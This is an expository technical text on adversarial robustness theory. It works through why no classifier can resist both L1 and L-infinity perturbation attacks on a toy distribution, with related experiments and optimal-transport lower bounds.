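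The spam data came from a 2007 collection of about 25,000 legitimate and 50,000 spam emails. Each of the 200 features recorded whether a selected term appeared in the email, and the attacker could add or remove terms. The malware data contained about 5,500 legitimate and 6,000 malicious PDF files, with 114 keyword counts as features. The attacker could only add keywords to these files, since removing one might break the file. In both cases the attacker knew the classifier completely and altered only malicious examples. Demontis and colleagues drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples from each dataset, trained on half, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over five repetitions.

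The machine with the L-infinity penalty degraded least on both datasets as the attacker changed more features, as the duality predicts for attacks that alter few features. The octagonal machine was reasonably secure with far fewer non-zero weights. The measure E did less well. On the PDF data the octagonal machine had a lower E than the standard one and was nevertheless more secure. Demontis and colleagues explain that E allows for changes in either direction, while this attacker could only increase a feature. (A large positive weight on a keyword is no weakness if the attacker can't remove the keyword.)

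The experiment is fairly small, and the tuning procedure selected for evenness and sparsity as well as accuracy, so the five machines differ somewhat from what a user would get by tuning for accuracy alone. Demontis and colleagues also altered images of the digit 9 to make classifiers read them as 8. Classifiers with the L-infinity and octagonal penalties were more secure against L1 attacks, while the standard machine and elastic net were more secure against L2 attacks. Demontis and colleagues did not run L-infinity attacks on any dataset.

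Guo and colleagues trained ten linear classifiers to separate the digits 1 and 7, with 99.17% clean accuracy. They then repeatedly deleted the smallest third of the remaining weights and retrained. Under an L-infinity attack with budget 0.1, accuracy tended to rise as they deleted weights, until the classifiers had too few left to work on clean images. The average L2 perturbation needed to fool the classifiers stayed about the same or fell slightly, from 2.0103 to 2.0009 after the first round of deletion.

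Marzi and colleagues made the input sparse instead. Their defence rewrites the image as a combination of wavelets (small localized patterns), keeps only the largest 2% of the coefficients, and passes the result to a retrained linear classifier. This reduced the accuracy lost to their L-infinity attack to between 1 and 4 percentage points, depending on whether the attacker took the defence into account. The attack was a single step, computed as if the perturbation would not change which coefficients are kept.

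Neither Demontis and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tested a single classifier against both L1 and L-infinity attacks, so these experiments support each half of the claim separately.

### No linear classifier resists both attacks on the toy distribution

Suppose a linear classifier g on the toy distribution puts a positive weight w0 on x0 and a positive weight s/√d on each spread-out feature. When x0 equals y, as it does on 95% of inputs, the spread-out features add d · (s/√d) · (α/√d) = αs to the average of y·g(x), so without an attack that average is w0 + αs.

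The L1 norm of the weights is w0 + s√d. Their L-infinity norm is w0, as long as w0 is at least s/√d. Subtracting each budget times the dual norm leaves

- after the L-infinity attack, w0 + αs − (2α/√d)(w0 + s√d) = w0(1 − 2α/√d) − αs
- after the L1 attack, w0 + αs − 2w0 = αs − w0

The two results add up to −2αw0/√d, which is negative, so they can't both be positive. In the running example they are 0.94w0 − 3s and 3s − w0, so increasing w0 raises the first and lowers the second by slightly more.

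Some inputs are still classified correctly when the average is negative, because the spread-out features add noise to the score. This noise has standard deviation s, so when x0 equals y, the robust accuracy against each attack is Φ(a/s), where a is the average left after that attack. If two numbers add up to less than zero, their values of Φ add up to less than 1. The remaining 5% of inputs, where x0 is −y, are worse for the classifier, because the averages left are −1.06w0 − 3s and 3s − 3w0, which add up to −4.06w0. The two robust accuracies therefore always total less than 100%.

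The table gives results in the running example for three values of w0, with s = 1. The averages are over inputs with x0 = y, and the accuracies are over all inputs.

| w0 | Average left after L-infinity | Average left after L1 | L-infinity accuracy | L1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | −2.54 | 2.51 | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| 3.1 | −0.09 | −0.10 | 44.2% | 43.7% |
| 6 | 2.64 | −3.00 | 94.6% | 0.1% |

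The first row is the classifier with the best clean accuracy, rescaled from the weights of 2.94 and 0.06 given earlier. It relies mostly on the spread-out features and is nearly useless against the L-infinity attack. With w0 = 6 the situation reverses. The compromise classifier in the middle row is wrong more than half the time under each attack. Any w0 between 3 and about 3.19 leaves both averages negative.

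Unequal weights on the spread-out features don't help. Let A be the sum of the absolute values of these weights. The features add at most ηA to the average of y·g(x), so on inputs where x0 equals y, that average is at most w0 − 2η|w0| − ηA after the L-infinity attack and at most w0 + ηA − 2|w0| after the L1 attack. Adding the two bounds cancels A and gives 2w0 − 2|w0| − 2η|w0|, which is never positive. On the other inputs w0 changes sign, and the total is still never positive. A bias raises y·g(x) for one label by exactly as much as it lowers it for the other, so pairing the L-infinity accuracy on one label with the L1 accuracy on the other removes it from the sum. This proves Theorem 1 for every linear classifier.

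### Where a nonlinear classifier could escape

The calculation relies on an attack having the same effect on a linear score for every input. A nonlinear classifier can use different features for different inputs and can also check for signs of an attack.

Suppose a classifier outputs the sign of x0 when x0 is within 0.06 of +1 or −1 but not exactly equal to either, and otherwise outputs the sign of the sum of the spread-out features. Suppose also that it faces the attacks that do the most damage to the linear classifiers in the table. The L-infinity attack turns an x0 of y into 0.94y and an x0 of −y into −1.06y. Both values meet the first condition, so the classifier uses x0 and is right 95% of the time. The L1 attack moves x0 by −2y, to −y or −3y, and leaves the other features alone. The classifier then uses their sum and is right 99.87% of the time.

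Neither result is a robust accuracy, because neither attack is the strongest one against this rule. An L-infinity attacker who knows the rule leaves x0 unchanged and shifts only the spread-out features, which lowers accuracy to 0.13%. But the linear calculation doesn't show how well this attack would work against other nonlinear rules, and there are far too many of them to check one by one.

Experiments also suggest that results for linear classifiers may not extend to neural networks. When Guo and colleagues deleted weights from nonlinear networks, robustness to L-infinity and L2 attacks improved together, unlike in their linear classifiers, until the networks became too sparse. A proof that covers every classifier needs perturbations that no classifier can detect, however complex it is.

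## The proof for every classifier, step by step

The most damaging attacks on linear classifiers leave x0 at values such as 0.94, which never occur in clean data, so a nonlinear classifier can detect them. Tramèr and Boneh prove Theorem 1 with two attacks that don't produce such values. The inputs one attack makes from positive examples have exactly the same distribution as the inputs the other makes from negative examples, so no classifier can label both correctly.

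### Two attacks that produce the same inputs

Let G+ and G− be the distributions of x0 under the labels +1 and −1, and let H+ and H− be the corresponding joint distributions of x1 to xd. Given the label, x0 is independent of the other features, so a clean positive input consists of independent draws from G+ and H+, written (G+, H+). A clean negative input is a draw from (G−, H−).

The L-infinity attacker adds

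r∞ = [0, −2yη, …, −2yη]

and the L1 attacker adds

r1 = [−2x0, 0, …, 0]

The first flips the spread-out features and the second flips x0, and each uses exactly the budget that Theorem 1 allows.

On positive inputs, r∞ changes H+ into H− and r1 changes G+ into G−. On negative inputs, they make the reverse changes. These changes are exact for any number of features.

| Label | Clean input | After r∞ | After r1 |
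|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (G+, H+) | (G+, H−) | (G−, H+) |
| −1 | (G−, H−) | (G−, H+) | (G+, H−) |

The mixed distribution (G+, H−) appears once in each row, and so does (G−, H+).

For instance, a positive example might start (+1, 0.50, −0.20, …). In the running example, r∞ lowers every spread-out feature by 0.06, which gives (+1, 0.44, −0.26, …). A negative example might start (−1, 0.44, −0.26, …), and the L1 attacker adds 2 to its x0 to get the same values. If the remaining features also match, the two attacked inputs are identical, so any classifier gets one of them wrong.

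A classifier can often detect an attack, because x0 and the sign of the spread-out sum disagree about 5% of the time on clean data and about 95% of the time after either attack. But the disagreement is equally likely to come from a positive input under r∞ and from a negative input under r1. If the classifier were also given which of the two attacks was used, it could undo the flip and be right 99.95% of the time, as on clean data.

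### Adding up the two accuracies

Let f be any classifier. Only two numbers about it matter for the proof:

- p+− is the probability that f outputs +1 on an input from (G+, H−)
- p−+ is the probability that f outputs +1 on an input from (G−, H+)

After r∞, positive inputs come from (G+, H−), where +1 is the right answer, and negative inputs come from (G−, H+), where −1 is. Each label has probability 1/2, so

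accuracy after r∞ = ½ p+− + ½ (1 − p−+)

After r1 the two distributions trade places:

accuracy after r1 = ½ p−+ + ½ (1 − p+−)

In the sum, p+− and p−+ cancel, and what remains is ½ + ½ = 1.

r∞ and r1 are each one of the perturbations an attacker may choose, so f's robust accuracies are no higher than the two accuracies above and add up to at most 1. Its robust risks therefore add up to at least 1, so its average risk is at least 1/2, which is Theorem 1.

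The table applies the formulas to five classifiers in the running example. The nonlinear rule follows x0 when x0 is slightly off ±1 and otherwise follows the spread-out sum.

| Classifier | p+− | p−+ | Accuracy after r∞ | Accuracy after r1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sign(x0) | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |
| sign(x1 + … + xd) | 0.13% | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Best classifier for clean data | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
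| Nonlinear rule | 0.13% | 99.87% | 0.13% | 99.87% |
| Always +1 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The nonlinear rule gains nothing from its check, because x0 is exactly +1 or −1 after both attacks.

Although the two accuracies always add up to 100%, the robust accuracies can add up to less. For sign(x0) they are 95% and 0%, since a real L1 attacker never corrects the classifier's mistakes. A more extreme case is a classifier with weights of 2.94 and −0.06, which follows x0 but gives the spread-out sum the wrong sign. It is right 99.95% of the time after r∞ but only 0.6% of the time on clean data. An attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so the classifier's robust accuracy against L-infinity attacks is at most 0.6%.

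### Why the classifier's design makes no difference

Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin for each input and uses r∞ on heads and r1 on tails. Positive and negative inputs are then both distributed as (G+, H−) half the time and (G−, H+) the other half, so the attacked input is independent of the label. Since the labels are equally common, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against this attacker. That accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracies after r∞ and r1, so the average is at most 50%.

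So the result doesn't depend on whether the classifier is linear or how many parameters it has. It also covers randomized classifiers, for which p+− and p−+ are probabilities over both the input and the classifier's random choices, and the same terms cancel. Randomization can help a defender when the attacker needs to know which rule the classifier will apply, but r∞ and r1 are the same for every rule.

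More training data can't help either, because the bound holds for every classifier that training could produce. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves a different kind of bound, for a single L-infinity attacker, that does depend on the amount of data. Its data are two normal classes with means +θ and −θ, and the learner must estimate θ from n examples. The attacker subtracts from each class the best estimate of its mean that the n examples allow, which makes the classes look alike to anyone who has seen only those examples. With more examples the estimate grows, until the shift no longer fits in the budget and the bound disappears. For a fixed budget, Schmidt and colleagues found that robust learning takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, up to a logarithmic factor. In the toy distribution, the coin-toss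 attack makes the classes indistinguishable even to someone who knows the whole distribution, including η and p0.

The L1 attacker can compute r1 from x0 alone, without the label. The L∞ attacker needs only the label and the value of η to compute r∞, which is the same for every input with that label. Neither attacker has to see the classifier's weights or query it, so the same attacked inputs work against every classifier. The definition of robust risk lets the attacker choose a perturbation after seeing the classifier, but these attackers could choose theirs beforehand. Even if the designer knew the formulas for r∞ and r1, the classifier's average accuracy would be at most 50%.

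### Perfect accuracy on clean data

The numbers p0, α and d do not appear in the sum of the two accuracies. Tramèr and Boneh allow any p0 of at least 0.5, including p0 = 1, where x0 always equals the label. In that case, the classifier sign(x0) is right on every input, whether clean or under an L-infinity attack with a budget below 1. The trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved between clean accuracy and L-infinity robustness no longer applies, because their bound contains the factor p0/(1 − p0), which grows without limit as p0 approaches 1.

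Theorem 1 holds at p0 = 1 just as it does at 0.95. An L1 attacker still fools sign(x0) every time, and the sum classifier's accuracies don't depend on p0. The conflict is between robustness to the two attacks, since achieving either kind alone barely reduces clean accuracy. The L-infinity defender can use sign(x0) and keep 100% clean accuracy, while the L1 defender can use the sum classifier, which has 99.87%.

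An L1 defender must lose a little clean accuracy, so the 0.13 points are not just a result of the two classifiers chosen. A classifier that is right on every clean input must follow x0 almost everywhere, because when x0 = +1 the label is +1 whatever values the spread-out features take. Such a classifier is wrong on almost every input after r1. The unavoidable loss of clean accuracy is tiny, however, and matters much less than losing all robustness to the other attack.

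### Unequal label frequencies

The proof assumes equally common labels when it gives each label a weight of 1/2. If the label is instead +1 with probability π, the coin-toss attacker still makes the input independent of the label, so no classifier can do better than always guessing the more common label. The average of the two accuracies is then at most the larger of π and 1 − π, which is the accuracy of that constant guess.

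With π = 0.8, the average accuracy is at most 80%, so the two accuracies add up to at most 160%. Only the constant guess +1 reaches this total, so no useful classifier resists both attacks. For instance, a classifier that is right 95% of the time after r∞ can output +1 on at most 25% of the inputs from (G−, H+). Since r1 turns positive examples into inputs from this same distribution, the classifier's accuracy after r1 is at most 20%.

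No classifier has a lower average risk than a constant guess, so the attacks are still mutually exclusive in that sense. But the constant guess has an average risk of 20%, so they no longer meet the printed threshold of 1/|C|.

### Dependence between the concentrated and spread-out features

Tramèr and Boneh also rely on x0 being independent of the spread-out features once the label is known. A weaker condition is enough. Write x0 = y·u, where u is +1 if x0 is right about the label and −1 if it is wrong, and write each spread-out feature as xi = yη + wi, where wi is its noise. Then

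- a positive input after r∞ has x0 = u and xi = −η + wi
- a negative input after r1 has x0 = u and xi = −η + wi

A positive input after r∞ and a negative input after r1 have the same distribution whenever u and the noise have the same joint distribution under both labels. The same holds with the labels swapped. So u and the noise may depend on each other in any way, as long as the dependence is the same for positive and negative inputs.

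For example, suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 when x0 is right and 2 when x0 is wrong. A classifier can estimate the standard deviation accurately from 10,000 features and then output x0 if the noise is small and −x0 if it is large. It is right on almost every input, whether clean or under any L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.06. After r1 it is wrong on almost every input, so its accuracies still add up to 100%.

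Now suppose the noise has standard deviation 1 when x0 is +1 and 2 when x0 is −1. The size of the noise then reveals the original x0 even if the L1 attacker changes x0. Let the classifier compute the root mean square of the spread-out features and output +1 if it is below 1.5 and −1 otherwise. The root mean square is close to 1 or close to 2, varying randomly by around 0.01. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can change it by at most 0.06, and an L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can change it by at most 0.02. The classifier therefore recovers the original x0 practically every time and is right 95% of the time against both attacks. The theorem fails for this distribution, even though the formulas for r∞ and r1 are unchanged. The reason is that r∞ no longer gives the spread-out features the distribution they have under the other label.

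The noise can also have any distribution, not just a normal one, and it can be correlated across features. The features can have different means, provided none is larger than η in absolute value. The proof only requires a rule that moves every input by at most ε∞ and turns H+ into H−, and another that does the reverse. Shifting the features by 2η is such a rule whenever the label affects them only by shifting them.

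### Features with only two values

The shift fails if x0 stays the same but each of the weak features x1 to xd is either +1 or −1, with mean yη. In the running example, each weak feature equals the label with probability 0.515. Their sum still has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of almost exactly 100, so its sign still matches the label on about 99.87% of clean inputs.

If an L-infinity attacker subtracts 0.06 from every feature of a positive input, the features become 0.94 and −1.06, which never occur in clean data. The classifier can round each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1, which removes the perturbation, and then take a majority vote. The vote keeps its clean accuracy of 99.87% against every L-infinity attack with a budget below 1.

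Rounding helps the L1 attacker, because pushing a feature from ±1 to zero, a change of 1, flips its vote and moves the total by 2. A budget of 2 therefore changes at most two votes and lowers the total by at most 4, from an average of 300 to 296. Accuracy is then about Φ(2.96) = 99.85%. The rounded vote thus resists both attacks, with an average risk below 0.2%, whereas Theorem 1 gives at least 50% for normal features.

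To flip these features properly, an attacker has to turn about 300 of the 10,000 from +1 to −1. This takes an L1 perturbation of about 600, the same as for normal features. The required L-infinity perturbation rises from 0.06 to 2, because each changed feature has to move the whole distance from +1 to −1. The signal is as spread out and each feature as weak as before, so spreading a signal thinly isn't enough to make it fragile to L-infinity perturbations unless the features' own noise also hides small shifts.

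Rounding also works when the features aren't exactly binary, but it works less well as the noise around the two values grows. Suppose each feature is ±1 plus normal noise with standard deviation s. When s = 0.5, the rounded vote has a calculated accuracy of about 94% against either attack. When s = 1, so many features lie close to zero that the L-infinity attacker changes the majority on most inputs, and accuracy falls to about 20%.

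Schmidt and colleagues introduced this kind of binary data, which they call the Bernoulli model, with the nearly black-and-white pixels of MNIST in mind. Each class has a vector of +1s and −1s, and each coordinate of an example matches its class vector with probability 1/2 + τ. They prove that if τ is at least of order d^(−1/4), which is about 0.1 for 10,000 features, a single training example is enough to learn a good linear classifier. Applied after rounding, this classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for any L-infinity budget below 1. In the running example, τ is 0.015, and a classifier learned from one example is right only about 54% of the time, so a learner would need more data.

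Schmidt and colleagues prove that without the rounding, no linear classifier achieves a small robust error once the L-infinity budget exceeds 3τ, which is 0.045 in the running example. An attack with a budget of 0.06 ruins the sum classifier just as it does with normal features, while the rounded vote loses no accuracy. Their paper covers only L-infinity attacks and how much data a learner needs, so the L1 figures above come from the running example, not their results.

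### Colliding pairs and lower bounds from optimal transport

The argument that no classifier can label two identical inputs differently also applies to data with no special structure. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) calls two examples adversarially indistinguishable if the attacker can turn both into the same input. When the examples have different labels, any classifier gets at most one of them right under attack. The more of the data one can divide into such pairs, the higher the minimum error of any classifier.

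Optimal transport is the mathematics of matching one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Bhagoji and colleagues match positive examples to negative ones, with a cost of 0 for an indistinguishable pair and 1 for any other pair. If C is the lowest average cost of any matching and the labels are equally common, then

lowest robust risk of any classifier = (1 − C)/2

For instance, suppose there are four examples of each class and at most three pairs can collide. Then C = 1/4 and the lowest risk is 3/8, since each of the three colliding pairs causes one error among the eight examples. The formula is exact because some classifier always reaches the bound.

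The formula allows the attacker almost any closed set of options for each input, including the set of all L-infinity perturbations with budget 0.06 together with all L1 perturbations with budget 2. On the toy distribution, we can match each positive example (x0, x1, …, xd) with the negative example (−x0, x1 − 2η, …, xd − 2η). The partners of the positive examples have exactly the distribution of the negative examples, so this matching is valid. Every pair collides, as in the numerical case above, so C = 0 and the union risk of any classifier is at least 1/2.

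Theorem 1 bounds the average risk, and its proof uses two collisions for each pair. The positive example under r∞ coincides with the negative one under r1, and the positive example under r1 coincides with the negative one under r∞. A classifier gets exactly one of the two attacked examples right at each point, so it gets half of the four wrong. If each pair collided at only one point, a classifier would have to get only one of the four wrong, which would lower the bound on the average risk to 1/4 and leave the bound on the union risk at 1/2.

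For two normal classes with means +μ and −μ and a single attacker, Bhagoji and colleagues work out the best matching. The attacker shifts the classes towards each other, and the matching pairs the points that land in the same place. A linear classifier reaches the resulting bound, so linear classifiers are optimal on normal data for more than just L-infinity attacks. This result requires the attacker's set to be convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The L-infinity and L1 sets are convex but their union isn't, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can choose between them.

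Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved the same kind of formula more simply and used it to calculate lower bounds on error under attack for four image datasets. The bounds were above zero, so no classifier could be perfectly accurate under attack, even on the training images. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, also uses optimal transport to derive bounds for every classifier, and contrasts them with earlier results that traced vulnerability to errors on clean data. This difference matters for the toy distribution with p0 = 1, where the lowest clean error is zero but the bound under attack is still 1/2.

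One can compute such a bound for real data by matching examples in a sample. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and treated two images as colliding if they were at most twice the attack budget apart. For L2 attacks, robustly trained neural networks had higher error than the minimum, and the gap widened as the budget grew, especially on CIFAR-10. For L-infinity attacks, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were less interesting.

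A low bound from a sample is weak evidence that robust classification is possible. On a sample from the toy distribution, this method would give a lowest risk of 0, although the lowest union risk on the distribution is 1/2. Two independent draws differ by about 1.1 on average in each spread-out feature, while the L-infinity attacker can move each feature by only 0.06 and the L1 attacker can move all of them by a total of 2. No sampled positive example would therefore collide with a sampled negative one. A classifier that memorized the sample could resist both attacks on those inputs, but it would fail on new ones.

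*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) extends the transport formula to labels with unequal frequencies, using a form of optimal transport that can match distributions of different total size. It also treats the problem as a game between the classifier and an attacker who can move each input up to a fixed distance. The lowest robust risk equals the ordinary error of the best classifier on some pair of attacked distributions within the attacker's reach. In ordinary Euclidean space, the game has an equilibrium, so the attacker can choose that pair before seeing the classifier without doing any worse. The coin-toss attacker plays this role on the toy distribution, but it chooses between two attacks instead of having a single distance limit.

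*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the bounds from error counts to other losses, for any number of classes and for classifiers that output probabilities instead of a single label. The results apply to cross-entropy, the loss that most training procedures minimize, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. On the toy distribution, both labels are equally likely after the coin-toss attack whatever the input, so the lowest possible average cross-entropy over r∞ and r1 is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. A classifier reaches this value only by giving each label a probability of 1/2 on every attacked input.

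## How large the two budgets must be

Theorem 1 fixes the budgets at ε∞ = 2η (0.06 in the running example) and ε1 = 2. Larger budgets only help the attackers, so the theorem also holds for every larger pair. With both budgets at zero, the best classifier is right 99.95% of the time, so the conflict begins somewhere in between. With ε∞ fixed at 0.06, the best achievable accuracy stays near 95% as the L1 budget grows, then falls to 50% at a single value. With ε1 fixed at 2, accuracy declines gradually as the L-infinity budget grows. The accuracies below are calculated from the distribution.

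### Budgets that a single signal survives

An attacker needs a budget of just over 1 in either norm to fool the classifier sign(x0). If ε1 is below 1, neither attacker can fool it, and its union accuracy is 95%.

The sum classifier, the opposite case, uses the sum of the spread-out features, which has a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. An L-infinity attacker lowers this sum by 10,000 · ε∞, so the classifier's accuracy is 97.7% at ε∞ = 0.01, 84.1% at 0.02, and 50% at 0.03. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 lowers the sum by only 2. Because both attacks lower the same sum, the stronger one breaks every input that the weaker one breaks, and the union accuracy is the lower of the two accuracies.

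Each simple classifier works until a budget reaches half the value in Theorem 1, because reducing a signal to zero takes half as much perturbation as flipping its sign. When both budgets are between half and the full value, both classifiers fail, but the theorem doesn't apply.

### A rule that detects an incomplete flip

Take ε∞ = 0.06 and ε1 = 1.9. The L1 attacker reduces sign(x0) to 0%, and the L-infinity attacker reduces the sum classifier to 0.13%. The following rule resists both attackers:

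- if |x0| is at least 1 − 2η = 0.94, output the sign of x0
- otherwise, output the sign of the sum of the spread-out features

An L-infinity attacker can move x0 by at most 0.06, so its absolute value stays at 0.94 or above and its sign doesn't change. The rule always uses x0 against this attacker and is right 95% of the time.

Suppose first that x0 equals the label and both are +1. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1.9 can lower x0 to −0.9, which is not low enough for the rule to treat it as −1. So either x0 stays at 0.94 or above and the rule gives the right answer, or the rule switches to the sum. Forcing the switch uses more than 0.06 of the budget, and the less than 1.84 that remains barely affects a sum with a mean of 300, which gives the right answer with probability Φ(2.98) = 99.86%. On the other 5% of inputs, x0 is already wrong and the attacker leaves it alone. The union accuracy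 is therefore 0.95 × 99.86% = 94.9%, or roughly p0 · Φ(α).

An L-infinity attacker with a budget of at least 0.03 can shift the mean of every spread-out feature to zero, leaving only x0 informative. Since x0 is right 95% of the time, no classifier can do much better than 95% accuracy against this attacker.

When x0 is −0.9, the rule can identify the attacker but not the original value, which could be +1 lowered by 1.9 or −1 raised by 0.1. It doesn't need the original value, because an attacker with an L1 budget can't change the sum much. The nonlinear rule discussed for linear classifiers failed because it ignored x0 whenever x0 was exactly +1 or −1, and an L-infinity attacker could make it do so by leaving x0 untouched. This rule uses x0 at those exact values, which is safe as long as an L1 attacker can't change either value into the other or come close.

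That protection ends at ε1 = 1.94. The attacker can then move x0 from +1 to −0.94, the rule accepts it, and accuracy against L1 attacks drops to 0%. No other classifier can exceed 50% average accuracy from that point on. The L-infinity attacker can flip the spread-out features of a positive example and also lower its x0 from +1 to 0.94. The L1 attacker can raise the x0 of a negative example from −1 to 0.94, a change of exactly 1.94. The two attacked inputs then have the same distribution and opposite labels, as in the proof of Theorem 1. The same happens at −0.94 for inputs whose x0 was wrong to begin with.

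The L1 budget of 2 in the theorem is therefore slightly larger than necessary. For any ε∞ from 2η up to 1, the two attacks become mutually exclusive exactly when

ε1 + ε∞ ≥ 2

because the attackers have to close the gap between −1 and +1 from both sides. Below that line the rule above works, with its cutoff set at 1 − ε∞. In higher dimensions 2η shrinks towards zero, and the L1 threshold for ε∞ = 2η approaches 2. The value of p0 doesn't enter into the threshold at all. It affects only how far accuracy falls there, and with p0 = 1 the fall is from 99.9% instead of 94.9%.

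Linear classifiers fall to 50% accuracy at about the same budget, but their accuracy declines steadily before that. The table compares the rule with a linear classifier whose weight on x0 makes the two attacks equally damaging, with the L-infinity budget fixed at 0.06.

| ε1 | Union accuracy, balanced linear classifier | Union accuracy, rule with cutoff 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 91.1% | 94.9% |
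| 1.5 | 77.9% | 94.9% |
| 1.75 | 60.0% | 94.9% |
| 1.9 | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| 1.94 | 47.5% | 0% |

A linear score falls in proportion to how far the attacker moves x0. Under the nonlinear rule, moving x0 has no effect until the flip is nearly complete, and then it has the full effect.

### The L-infinity limit is gradual

Suppose the L1 attacker has the full budget of 2 and ε∞ is below 0.06. The L1 attacker can then flip x0 completely, which leaves no trace. The L-infinity attacker can only partly flip the spread-out features, but the noise in those features hides that the flip is incomplete.

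A classifier can still do better than either simple rule by combining the two signals. It adds 5,000 · ε∞ to the sum if x0 is positive, subtracts the same amount if x0 is negative, and outputs the sign of the result. For ε∞ = 0.03 the adjustment is 150.

Suppose x0 equals the label. The L-infinity attack lowers the sum by 10,000 · ε∞, and the adjustment restores half of that. The L1 attack barely changes the sum but makes the adjustment count against the label instead of for it. Under either attack, the total has a mean of about 300 − 5,000 · ε∞ in the direction of the label. Tramèr and Boneh use a rule of this form, with other parameters, as an example of a classifier that is at least 65% accurate against both attacks.

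| ε∞ (ε1 = 2) | Union accuracy, sum classifier | Union accuracy, sum adjusted by x0 | Ceiling on any classifier's average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.7% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| 0.045 | 6.7% | 73.2% | 77.3% |
| 0.054 | 0.8% | 58.3% | 61.8% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 47.1% | 50.0% |

The ceiling in the last column comes from the proof of Theorem 1 with a weaker L-infinity attack. A positive example under this attack has its usual x0, while the sum of its spread-out features has mean 300 − 10,000 · ε∞. A negative example under r1 has the same distribution of x0 and a sum with mean −300. The only thing that separates them is the distance between the two means, 600 − 10,000 · ε∞. The best possible accuracy at telling two equally likely normal distributions apart, when they have the same spread, is Φ of half the distance between their means, measured in standard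 deviations. Here that is

Φ( (300 − 5,000 · ε∞) / 100 ) = Φ( α (1 − ε∞/2η) )

The other pair, negative examples under the L-infinity attack and positive examples under r1, has the same ceiling, so that ceiling applies to every classifier's average accuracy.

How gradually the ceiling declines depends on α. With α = 3, it falls below 97.7% once ε∞ exceeds a third of 2η. With α = 10, the spread-out features together would be stronger and the ceiling would stay above 97.7% until ε∞ reached 80% of 2η. The limit on ε∞ would then look almost as sharp as the one on ε1.

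A large L1 budget can make up for an L-infinity budget below 2η, although the exchange rate is terrible for the attacker. To make a positive and a negative example collide, the two attackers must together close a gap of 2 in x0 and of 0.06 in each spread-out feature. The L-infinity attacker closes up to ε∞ of the gap in every coordinate, and the L1 attacker must pay for the rest:

ε1 ≥ (2 − ε∞) + d(2η − ε∞) for ε∞ up to 2η

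At ε∞ = 0.06 the formula again gives an L1 budget of 1.94. The L1 attacker needs about 102 at ε∞ = 0.05 and about 302 at 0.03, because with 10,000 features, each 0.01 decrease in ε∞ adds about 100 to the required L1 budget. The budget given by the formula is sufficient for mutual exclusion. It is at most 2 above the true threshold, since the sum classifier has an average accuracy above 50% whenever ε1 is below d(2η − ε∞).

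### A concentrated feature with noise of its own

The sudden drop at ε1 = 1.94 occurs because x0 takes only the values −1 and +1, so any value in between reveals a partial flip. Real measurements are rarely so clean, and the gap between 1 and 2 may shrink when x0 is noisy as well.

For their result on image rotations, Tramèr and Boneh replace the two-valued x0 by a normal one with mean y and variance 1/α², and describe the change as a technicality that doesn't qualitatively alter their earlier results. Theorem 1 does survive it, at the same budgets. The L1 attack needs a small repair, however. The perturbation −2x0 now exceeds the budget of 2 whenever |x0| is above 1, which happens on about half the inputs. The attacker adds −2y instead, which turns the distribution of x0 under one label exactly into its distribution under the other. (Unlike −2x0, this perturbation requires knowing the label.)

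In the running example, x0 has a standard deviation of 1/3, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, as often as the sign of the sum does.

To see what smaller budgets do, write them as fractions of the theorem's budgets, ε1 = 2c1 and ε∞ = 2c∞η, with c1 and c∞ between 0 and 1. Let the L1 attacker shift x0 by −2c1·y and the L-infinity attacker shift each spread-out feature by −2c∞·yη. Compare a positive example after the L-infinity attack with a negative example after the L1 attack:

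| | Positive, after L-infinity | Negative, after L1 | Difference | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of x0 | 1 | −1 + 2c1 | 2(1 − c1) | 2α(1 − c1) |
| Mean of each spread-out feature | η − 2c∞η | −η | 2η(1 − c∞) | 2η(1 − c∞) |

The d differences in the spread-out features combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle. Together they amount to √d · 2η(1 − c∞), which is 2α(1 − c∞). Adding the x0 difference in the same way gives a total distance of

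2α √( (1 − c1)² + (1 − c∞)² )

Half of this distance determines the best possible accuracy, and the other pair of attacked classes is the mirror image. So for every classifier

average accuracy ≤ Φ( α √( (1 − c1)² + (1 − c∞)² ) )

The table gives this ceiling for α = 3 when both budgets are the same fraction c of their values in the theorem. The last column is the calculated union accuracy of one linear rule, the sign of 3x0 + 0.01(x1 + … + xd), which gives the two signals equal influence.

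| c | ε1 | ε∞ | Ceiling on average accuracy | Union accuracy of the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 0.057 | 58% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.054 | 66% | 62% |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.045 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.03 | 98% | 98% |

The formula gives an upper bound on accuracy because it assumes two fixed attacks, and real attackers may find something worse for a given classifier. Here the L-infinity attacker can also move x0 by ε∞, which the formula ignores. Accounting for this replaces 1 − c1 with 1 − c1 − c∞η and lowers the bound a little. The linear rule comes within about five points of the bound in every row, so a nonlinear rule could improve on it only slightly.

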